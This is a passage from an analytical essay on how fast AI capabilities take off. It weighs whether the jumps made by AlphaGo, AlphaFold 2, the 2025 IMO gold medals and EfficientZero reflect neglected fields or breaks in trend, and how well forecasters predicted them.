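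Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, broad software systems need complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no reason to think this was the last tool anyone would need. He also argued that innovation can be uneven in a single product while the economy grows steadily, because the economy averages over many products. He compared the scope of a Go program to that of a product, and the scope of an AI that could do most human work to that of a nation. Hanson asked people who expected otherwise to collect data on software projects and show that some kinds of AI bring unusually large and general gains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he later said that examples of large, uneven innovations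 could change his mind.

Hanson seems right that the Go result is little evidence about breadth. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, but those games also have exact rules, no hidden information and an unlimited supply of practice games. As Brundage had said of the first AlphaGo, this was progress towards general ways of building narrow systems. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about simplicity. In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of the MIRI essay also applied to GPT-3, which used an off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computing power to beat many specialised programs. A year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of everyone else. So a simple design had succeeded at a much broader range of tasks, but with a much smaller lead than DeepMind's in Go.

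### Neglect or a threshold?

The best evidence for a threshold in Go is that the network and the search work much better together than apart. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without search. The programs of 2012, which had search but no comparable network, were rated about 2,000. The complete program reached 5,185. Someone who had seen only the separate parts would probably have underestimated the combination.

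But programs with weaker neural networks already combined them with tree search, and they got better as their networks did. Facebook's program played like a strong amateur, the first AlphaGo like a professional, and AlphaGo Lee like a champion. More hardware also raised AlphaGo's rating gradually. Yudkowsky worries about a threshold at which the last part suddenly makes everything work. If Go had such a threshold, programs just short of it should have gained little from their networks, but they gained a lot.

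Yudkowsky observed that AlphaGo contained little new technology. This can support either explanation, since it also suggests that someone with enough money and expertise could have built AlphaGo sooner if they had wanted to.

Later progress suggests that Go had been neglected. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street released by 2020, cut the computing power needed to train a very strong Go program from scratch by a factor of about 40, according to Jang on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Jang isn't sure whether KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero. He says that, with AI models helping to write the code, a few thousand dollars' worth of rented computing can now do what once took a whole team at DeepMind. DeepMind had evidently left large efficiency gains for others to find, as one would expect in a field where serious work had only recently begun.

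KataGo gives less support to the idea that the need for heavy spending prevents surprises. If a 40-fold saving was possible all along, a small group with the right ideas could perhaps have made much of the same jump on a far smaller budget than DeepMind's.

Judging by the staff and hardware figures, Go was probably not a crowded domain before DeepMind arrived. Suppose someone who knew only those figures would be 90 percent sure that Go was neglected. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier for neglected and crowded domains, the jump should raise that person's probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to about 35 percent.

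## How large was the jump in protein structure prediction, and had the field been neglected?

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a protein-prediction contest in 2020, was two to eight years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one draws the trend. That jump is probably smaller than the one in Go but harder to explain by neglect. Dozens of academic groups had worked on the problem for decades, and by 2020 many of them were using neural networks too.

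### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory often takes years. The order of the amino acids is much easier to find, so researchers have long tried to compute the shape from it.

Early methods looked good in published papers but tended to fail when other scientists tried them on new proteins, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. In 1994 the computational biologist John Moult co-founded a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just solved or are about to solve, and release only the amino-acid sequences, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) explain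 in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

The main accuracy score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and measure the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent within those distances scores 70. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who has competed in CASP, gives a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, a roughly correct overall fold about 50 and an accurate fold about 70, while scores above 90 also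 require the small details to be right. Because experiments contain errors too, a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result.

### How the first AlphaFold worked

The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in 2018, relied on evidence of how proteins fold from the way related proteins evolved. Suppose a positively charged amino acid and a negatively charged one are close together in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold the protein in shape. If the negative one mutates into a positive one, the protein may no longer fold unless the other amino acid also changes. Researchers therefore line up the sequences of many related proteins and look for positions that tend to change together, which are probably close together in the folded protein.

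AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) traces the academic work behind AlphaFold. The first successful groups used statistics to predict which pairs of amino acids were in contact, then searched for a shape that fitted those contacts. Others passed the contacts to more elaborate folding programs. By 2016, Jinbo Xu's group was using residual networks to predict the contacts more accurately. DeepMind also used this image-recognition design in AlphaGo Zero. A few weeks before the 2018 results came out, Xu published a version that predicted the distances between amino acids instead of whether they touched.

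DeepMind had apparently arrived at the same idea independently, and extended it. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair, whereas AlphaFold kept the probabilities of all possible distances. DeepMind combined these into a smooth energy function, which is lowest when the pairs are at likely distances, and adjusted the protein's shape in small steps to lower the energy. The team had first tried more complicated folding methods, and discovered only halfway through the contest that this simple one worked. AlQuraishi attributes about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas like these and the rest to the engineering of the neural network.

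### What AlphaFold 2 changed

DeepMind tried to build on the 2018 system but eventually stopped making progress, according to John Jumper, who led the project. The team then designed a new system, which *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) calls "entirely different" from its predecessor.

Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of positions, but AlphaFold 2 works with the sequences themselves. It uses attention, a technique from language models in which a network learns how much weight to give each part of its input when it processes another part. The network repeatedly updates its representation of the sequences and its estimates of how pairs of amino acids relate.

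A second part of the network turns this information into positions for the atoms. DeepMind built some basic geometry into the design, such as the fact that rotating a protein does not change its shape. Because the network produces the final structure itself, training can adjust all its parts together to make that structure more accurate. In 2018, DeepMind had trained the network only to predict distances and used a separate procedure for the folding.

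The program then feeds its results back into the network several times. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student's account of the conference, reports that in graphs DeepMind showed there, the first attempts often scored 70 to 80 and later ones rose above 90. AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own error for each amino acid, and these estimates were quite reliable.

### The size of the two jumps

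AlQuraishi compared the 2018 result with the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. He found that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress, or 3.6 years' worth in two years, which put it 1.6 years ahead of trend. The second-best group made almost exactly one contest's worth.

He warns that this comparison depends heavily on the few contests he used for the trend. Accuracy on the hardest proteins had barely changed in roughly the decade before 2012, so a trend that included those years would make the same gain look much larger. Measured in points, academic groups made about as much progress between 2014 and 2016 as AlphaFold did in 2018, but their progress didn't make headlines.

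The longer record from Kryshtafovych and colleagues is also uneven. The contact figures in this table show how often the best methods' most confident predictions of contacts between distant parts of the chain were correct.

| CASP rounds | Accuracy of predicted contacts | Best models of the hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | Stuck at about 20% | Mostly poor |
| 2016 | Just under 50% | Better, but often still poor |
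| 2018 | About 70% | GDT_TS above 60 |
| 2020 | No further gain | GDT_TS about 85 |

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all the proteins, and it scored above 90 on 58 of the 92 protein sections that the assessors used. Its lead over the other teams was also unusually large. Assessors give each prediction a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it beats the average prediction for that protein, and add up each team's scores. AlphaFold 2's total was 244.0 and the next group's was 90.8, but this gap can't be converted into years of progress.

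*Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) gives the best figures for the size of the jump, which are average scores on difficult proteins. The best models of 2018 averaged 62. In 2020 the best models from everyone except DeepMind averaged 66.5, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6. The other teams therefore gained 4.5 points in two years. At that pace, AlphaFold 2's gain of 22.6 points would have taken ten years instead of two, which puts the program eight years ahead.

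Eight years is probably too high. The proteins were harder in 2020, which hides some of the other teams' progress, and the 2018 average presumably includes DeepMind's own models. In 2018, AlQuraishi calculated that if progress continued at the faster rate that included AlphaFold, the average score on hard proteins would reach about 85 in two more contests, in 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, only two years early by this measure. But this trend already includes DeepMind's first jump, which makes the second look smaller.

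Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. They may still understate the practical change, because a model becomes much more useful once it is about as accurate as an experiment. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, told Scientific American that his laboratory had spent a decade trying to find the structure of a bacterial protein, and that AlphaFold 2's prediction gave them the structure in half an hour.

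### What had the field neglected?

In 2018, dozens of academic groups were working on protein structure prediction, with probably a few hundred people in all, while DeepMind's team had about ten. AlQuraishi contrasts the field with Go, which only a handful of people had worked on and which had no direct use outside the game. He still calls the protein problem "badly neglected" and blames both universities and drug companies.

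AlQuraishi's main complaint about universities is poor coordination. Groups kept their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so they learned from one another only every two years, while machine-learning researchers typically share results every few months. This hurt them in 2018, when Xu's group had better information about distances but a simple folding program, and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, had a sophisticated folding program but still used yes-or-no contacts. AlQuraishi thinks a system combining Xu's distance information with Zhang's folding program might have rivalled AlphaFold, but nobody built one.

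Kryshtafovych and colleagues agree that the field was fragmented. They think the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but that these were spread over many competing groups. They say the American funding system encourages this. I see no reason to doubt their account, since as organisers they knew the teams well.

AlQuraishi notes that academic laboratories also employed almost no professional software engineers at competitive salaries, although training a large neural network is largely a software problem. DeepMind's staff stayed in their jobs for years and worked towards one goal, while students and junior researchers in universities come and go and need publications of their own.

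The evidence on computing power is more mixed. DeepMind trained the final AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware that it equated with 100 to 200 GPUs. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group reports that the two leading academic groups, Zhang's and David Baker's, each used about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. DeepMind therefore had 25 to 50 times as much hardware, which also let it test ideas much faster. But Baker's group had already beaten the first AlphaFold with a smaller network, trRosetta, so a shortage of chips had not stopped academics from catching up with DeepMind's 2018 result.

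The Oxford account estimates that renting the hardware for one final training run would have cost between $25,000 and $200,000, and that all the computing for the project cost several million dollars. Drug companies could easily have paid for this, but AlQuraishi says they had spent almost nothing on better prediction methods. They may have had little reason to spend more. In his 2020 essay, he says that accurate structures would probably not change drug discovery much in the short term, because most of the cost comes at later stages.

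The case for neglect is therefore strongest for coordination and engineering, weaker for computing power, and poor for the number of researchers. Many researchers worked in the field, but few teams had the money and staff of an industrial laboratory, so it was not clearly crowded. Using the earlier illustrative figures, someone who thought the field was as likely to be crowded as not would raise their probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 41 percent after the jump.

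### Why this case is harder than Go

The 2018 jump fits the neglect explanation fairly well. DeepMind applied strong engineering to methods developed largely by academics, and Xu said its approach was broadly similar to those of other teams using AI. The gain was modest, and by 2020 other groups had substantially surpassed the first AlphaFold. Even automatic servers performed about as well as it had, although DeepMind had released only part of the program's code.

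The 2020 jump is harder to explain by neglect, because the other teams had known for two years that DeepMind was competing and roughly how its first program worked. About half the teams mentioned deep learning in their summaries, and both Baker's and Zhang's groups had adopted many of AlphaFold's ideas. If the field had lagged mainly because it failed to import existing methods, most of the easy gains should have been gone by then. Yet AlphaFold 2 scored 18 points higher on difficult proteins than the best models from all the other teams.

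DeepMind's experience also counts against an explanation based only on resources. It had money, engineers and chips throughout, but its attempts to extend its 2018 design stalled until it changed course and adopted a different one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues similarly say that DeepMind built its 2018 methods directly on ideas from the CASP community, but implemented new insights of its own in 2020.

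A defender of the neglect explanation can reply that attention came from outside the field, and that academics could not easily have explored such large designs on a few GPUs. This is reasonable, but it uses "neglect" in a broader sense than the Go example does. Few people had seriously tried Go, whereas many had tried protein structure prediction, but in small, separate groups without enough engineers. That description could fit a great many scientific fields.

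There is some evidence for a threshold. AlQuraishi had built one of the first programs that, like AlphaFold 2, went from input to final structure in a single trainable system. It did poorly in 2018, partly because it did not use information from co-evolving amino acids, as the leading programs did. So training the whole system together, one of AlphaFold 2's main ingredients, had achieved little without the others. Contact prediction had also not improved for 14 years, despite a huge increase in available sequences, until better statistical methods sharply raised its accuracy in 2016.

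AlphaFold 2 seems to have worked to some degree even without all its parts. Its first predictions of a structure, made before it fed its results back into the network, were often already better than the other teams' average on hard proteins. Nobody outside DeepMind saw how the score rose during development, and because the contest is held every two years, fast but gradual progress can look like a single jump. Neglect probably explains most of the 2018 gain, while the 2020 gain probably also needed a better design that more money alone would not have produced.

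### What happened after 2020

Other researchers caught up quickly. DeepMind only outlined its changes at the 2020 conference, and AlQuraishi complained that the talk contained almost no detail. Within a year, Baker's group still reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's with its own deep-learning system. By then, DeepMind had published its full method and released extensive code.

For single proteins, no second jump followed. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. They think that for most proteins the predictions already agree with experiments about as well as experimental error allows. The best single entry in 2024 did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, mostly by producing fewer bad models.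 The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that no fold went unpredicted that year, and calls single-domain fold prediction "nearly solved".

This plateau is weak evidence about whether progress would have stayed fast with more room to improve, because a score that can hardly rise above the low nineties has to level off soon after a jump to 92.

There was another jump in predicting protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. Progress was small in 2020, but in 2022 accuracy at the surfaces where the chains meet rose enormously, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute directly to AlphaFold methods. This was a catch-up jump in a neighbouring domain, and it came after the methods had become public. The gain in 2024 was smaller and may partly reflect easier targets.

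The same approach has worked much less well for RNA, a molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. In 2024 the best deep-learning programs were still no better than traditional ones, and both did badly when no similar structure was known. The most likely reason is a shortage of data, since researchers have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. A powerful method can therefore fail to produce a jump even when many people are trying to apply it.

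CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau". Its latest round concentrated on the remaining weak areas, such as RNA and the binding of antibodies to their targets. CASP told experimenters that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. This selection makes the new scores hard to compare with earlier ones.

The results of an international protein structure prediction competition came out at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures. That sounds more like a refinement of existing methods than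 another jump like AlphaFold 2, though rankings alone don't show how much accuracy improved.

General-purpose AI has also begun to reach the field. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng 2026) tested whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own programs, could predict protein structures within a fixed time. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of known sequences and structures, but much worse without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

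## Who was surprised, and what do missed forecasts show?

Yudkowsky thinks the people who find Christiano's case for slow takeoff convincing are the sort who were surprised by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2. If he is right, those surprises count against Christiano's view. But a forecast can be badly wrong even when progress is smooth, so it matters why each forecast missed.

One possible cause of a missed forecast is a hidden project, where the forecaster didn't know that a team was working on the problem, or how far it had got. Another is an underestimated trend, where progress was steady but faster than the forecaster expected. The remaining cause is a break in trend, where even someone who knew about every project and extended the old trend correctly would have been wrong.

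Only a break in trend is evidence for a fast takeoff. An underestimated trend is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner. A hidden project is a reason to expect outsiders to get less warning than insiders, who may have watched the system improve week by week.

### Forecasts about Go

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that Go programs had been gaining about one amateur rank a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years when Wired asked him in 2014, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about eight years early.

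Only part of that miss was a break in trend. At the 200 rating points a year that Christiano estimated, programs would have reached Lee Sedol's level in mid-2020. AlphaGo was therefore about four years ahead of the ratings trend, and the other four years of the miss came from expecting slower progress than Christiano estimated. This split is rough because "about a decade" is a round number.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, had a question on whether a program would beat a top Go player during 2016. The median forecast was around 30 percent until January 2016, when DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui the previous October. It then rose to 90 percent. The earlier forecasts were too low mainly because DeepMind had not yet disclosed a program that already existed. Even the 30 percent may have reflected some news of the project, because DeepMind's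 co-founder Demis Hassabis had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

Just before the match with Lee Sedol, forecasters on Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance of winning. Those on Good Judgment Open, a similar site, gave it 65 percent.

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time. He used the figure as his example of superforecasters failing. Readers looked up the old forecasts and pointed out that they didn't match his account. He may have had another group of forecasters in mind, but the forecasts that people could find leaned towards an AlphaGo win.

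The correction weakens his claim that AlphaGo caught the gradualists off guard, at least for the match itself. It doesn't affect the 2014 forecasts, which were wrong by years, including one by a leading Go programmer. It is harder to check whether GPT-3 was a surprise. Metaculus forecasters had expected more progress on a standard language-model test in 2019 than occurred, but mostly because the question was badly designed.

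### Forecasts about protein structure

From early 2019, Metaculus forecasters put the probability of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 above 80 percent. AlphaFold 2 didn't technically meet the question's strict criteria, and it probably arrived sooner than most of them expected. But with such a distant deadline, it's hard to tell from the forecast when they expected a breakthrough. If the chance was the same every year, 80 percent by 2031 is about 13 percent a year, or nearly one in four by the end of 2020.

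AlQuraishi's expectations are more informative, because he knew the field well and had specific scores in mind. After the 2018 contest, he predicted the median GDT_TS would be between 70 and 90 in 2022. He didn't expect most proteins to score above 90 until the late 2020s. When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed its median was around 80, which would already have been two years ahead of his prediction. A few days later he learned it was 92.4. He wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he had never thought he would see science move so fast.

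Janet Thornton, who had worked on proteins for 50 years, had also begun to think that nobody would solve the protein-folding problem in her lifetime, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*.

AlQuraishi had expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, but AlphaFold 2's was 1.6 ångströms. He knew that DeepMind was competing, so a hidden project doesn't explain the miss. He thinks the second-best group's results in 2020 were about in line with his forecast. He had predicted progress quite well except at DeepMind, which is good evidence of a break in trend.

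AlQuraishi says the forecast missed because the problem was still a scientific one. In an engineering problem, he says, experts know which pieces they need, even if putting them together will take enormous effort. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew how to get from the sequence to an accurate structure, so the answer could have been a year or a century away. A ten-year estimate for such a problem should have very wide error bars, and missing by eight years is less shocking than it would be for building a bridge.

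### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In their 2021 discussions, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed about that would be resolved within a few years. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8 percent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, and when he didn't offer a higher number, Christiano treated it as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually number six.

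Christiano first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. In some years four or five correct solutions are enough for gold, and some kinds of problems, such as geometry and inequalities, suit machines well. He thought a conventional theorem-proving program might get lucky in one of the four years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked only their reputations. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so a gold would earn Yudkowsky log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano accepted the arithmetic but thought a much smaller update was reasonable, because neither of them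 had considered the question very carefully.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced scores of 35 out of 42, which was exactly the threshold for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both used general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without access to other software. Each solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. The contest's own graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. (AI mathematics has since gone far beyond school competitions.)

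Christiano confirmed the result, and a prediction market on the bet paid out to people who had backed gold. Yudkowsky therefore won the main bet, though Christiano was right to doubt that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky had never presented the bet as a test of his whole view. He stressed that they had arrived at it only after he named several events he thought more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. These included the world economy doubling within four years, before the world ends, and companies spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid economic growth, but it was hard to find terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended.

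### What the gold medal says about takeoff

Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff" (a fast one) from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. He gave gold an 8 percent chance overall, so the second update implies that he thought it was about 13 percent likely if takeoff would be fast and about 6 percent likely if it would be slow. He planned to update somewhat less if the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

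Christiano's other comments suggest an even smaller update. He wrote that gold would be weak evidence about whether trends can be trusted, because AI had almost no record at the Olympiad to extrapolate from, and about crowded domains, because few people had invested in theorem proving. He expected to update towards fast takeoff because gold would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily scaling up models. But the winning systems were versions of the general models that the companies were already scaling up, and OpenAI said it had done very little work specific to the Olympiad.

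The forecasts also moved well before the event. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces the median predicted date for an AI gold medal:

| Date of forecast | Median predicted year of gold |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 |
| July 2022 | 2029 |
| July 2023 | 2028 |
| July 2024 | 2026 |

The medal doesn't seem to have been a break in trend, since the predicted date did not stay far off until the announcement. Forecasters had been revising it for years, and by July 2024 they were only about a year out. That month, Google DeepMind announced a score of 28 points, enough for silver, though its system took longer than the students were allowed.

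The 2025 exam was also unusually favourable. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, to show that five of the six problems were easy or medium, which had happened only one other time since 2000. The sixth was very hard. Epoch AI therefore interprets the gold medal as an incremental gain in reliability.

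There is some evidence on the other side. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised even many of his colleagues. Grok 4, which was already publicly available, scored only 11.9 percent on the same exam, compared with 83 percent for the two winners. The result would have looked like an enormous leap to anyone who followed only released models.

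Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the prediction market about the bet, that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. That assessment seems about right. If his forecasts are well calibrated, progress that fast should happen about one time in ten. This suggests he underestimated the trend, but a break in the trend isn't needed to explain it. Two companies also reached the same score in the same month with somewhat different methods, which is more typical of a field advancing together than of one team discovering a crucial technique. The forecasts therefore missed mostly because they underestimated the trend, and outsiders were further off because the companies had not released their models.

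### Forecasting tournaments

Yudkowsky and Christiano were both less surprised than the superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to what later happened on four measures of AI progress. These include MATH, a set of competition math problems; MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects; and QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts.

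| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Christiano's 8 percent was almost the same as the experts' figure for the Olympiad, and Yudkowsky's 16 percent was about seven times the superforecasters'.

These participants expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. That fits the idea that people often miss because they don't trust trends enough. However, the rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so its success doesn't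 show that it would have predicted the AI results.

People who work on AI have made the same mistake. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad project, recalled a forecast he made for his PhD adviser in 2021. He predicted that the best AI would score 30 percent on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Forecasters who took rapid progress seriously did much better in AI Digest's later survey for 2025. Most of the 421 participants had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the year-end results.

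| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

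The starting figures are slightly out of date because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best scores to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. All five benchmarks still improved a lot, and the forecasters were close on most of them. The miss on Cybench may have had little to do with AI ability, since many participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

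Revenue is the best candidate for a break in trend. Many survey participants expected it to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that it grew about 4.8-fold from $6.4 billion, a starting point the survey had understated. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. But revenue is weak evidence of a jump in ability, because it depends on customers and prices as well as on what the models can do.

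People who expect fast progress can also overestimate it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes a takeoff driven by automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that the length of coding tasks AI can do was growing about two-thirds as fast as on the graph the team originally shared. That graph contained an error, and progress almost exactly matched the team's corrected model. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

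*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts would have been quite accurate if they had taken what the leaders expected within six months and assumed it would take six to eighteen months. If such a simple rule works, recent progress was probably steadier than most forecasters' surprise suggests.

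### Does the surprise add any evidence?

Among these misses, Go and protein structure prediction show the clearest breaks in trend, and those jumps already count as evidence for a fast takeoff. AlQuraishi's surprise reflects the same jump in protein structure prediction, so someone who has already updated on AlphaFold 2's scores shouldn't update again just because an expert didn't expect them.

People can make past progress look smooth or abrupt by their choice of measure or starting date, as in the dispute over units in Go. Forecasts written down beforehand help with this problem because nobody can adjust them later. AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years earlier than AlQuraishi expected, which supports the higher end of the two-to-eight-year range. However, he published only some of his expectations before the 2020 contest, and he recalled the prediction about scores above 90 afterwards.

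Famous misses are also a biased sample of forecasts. People remember the forecasts that failed, and Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the Olympiad for their bet because it was where he disagreed most with Christiano's first guesses.

Yudkowsky draws the more general lesson that the future is hard to predict, and Christiano accepted that a gold medal would be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Wider error bars make both a very fast and a very slow takeoff more likely, so by themselves they don't favour either side. The tournament results also don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and how likely they thought AI or other dangers were to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

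## Can the neglect explanation be proved wrong?

After a jump, someone can nearly always point to work that too few people had been doing. Dozens of academic groups worked on protein structure, yet AlQuraishi called the problem badly neglected. He had good reasons, but if people call every domain neglected once it has jumped, the neglect explanation predicts nothing.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a jump that neglect could not explain. EfficientZero, a program by researchers in Beijing and Berkeley, had learned to play Atari games from two hours of play per game. He described the result as "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. Two days later he agreed that the result did not falsify that view if the gain was only fourfold.

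### What EfficientZero did

The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 steps of play, or about two hours, in each of 26 games. A score of 0 means the program plays no better than random button presses, and 100 percent means it matches a human who has also had about two hours to practice. Ye, Liu and colleagues report in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that EfficientZero averaged 190 percent, with a median of 116 percent. The previous best program, SPR, averaged 70 percent. DQN, an early DeepMind program, had averaged 220 percent, but with 500 times as much play.

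EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. MuZero doesn't need to know a game's rules, because it learns an internal model of the game and searches that model for good moves. But it trains the model only on rewards, moves and estimates of future reward, which provide little information per frame. EfficientZero also predicts its own next internal state and compares the prediction with the state it computes from the next real frame. That comparison involves hundreds of numbers, so the program learns much more from each frame.

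Ye and colleagues also made two smaller changes. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say in which frame. EfficientZero also relies less on old games, which it played when it was worse. Removing the comparison of internal states lowers the average score from 190 to 88 percent, while removing either smaller change alone lowers it to about 148 percent.

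SPR already made a very similar comparison, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, but it didn't use its model to plan ahead.

### The argument over EfficientZero

Yudkowsky considered MuZero the central current approach to AGI and believed DeepMind had worked hard on it. He admitted he didn't know how much play MuZero would need to match the new program.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that the new scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the old record, which he didn't find crazy. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores means little, and that they should ask how many times more play the older method would need to reach the same score. Christiano agreed. Nobody had measured this. When Yudkowsky wrote to the paper's first author, he learned that the team had lacked the time and computing power to do it.

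The writer Gwern Branwen made a rough estimate from a graph in the paper. MuZero reached about 50 percent of human performance with the same amount of play that took EfficientZero to 190 percent. If MuZero's score kept rising in proportion to play, it would need 190 ÷ 50 = 3.8 times as much play to match EfficientZero. This may be too low, because programs usually learn more slowly as they improve. Christiano also suspected the true figure was above four.

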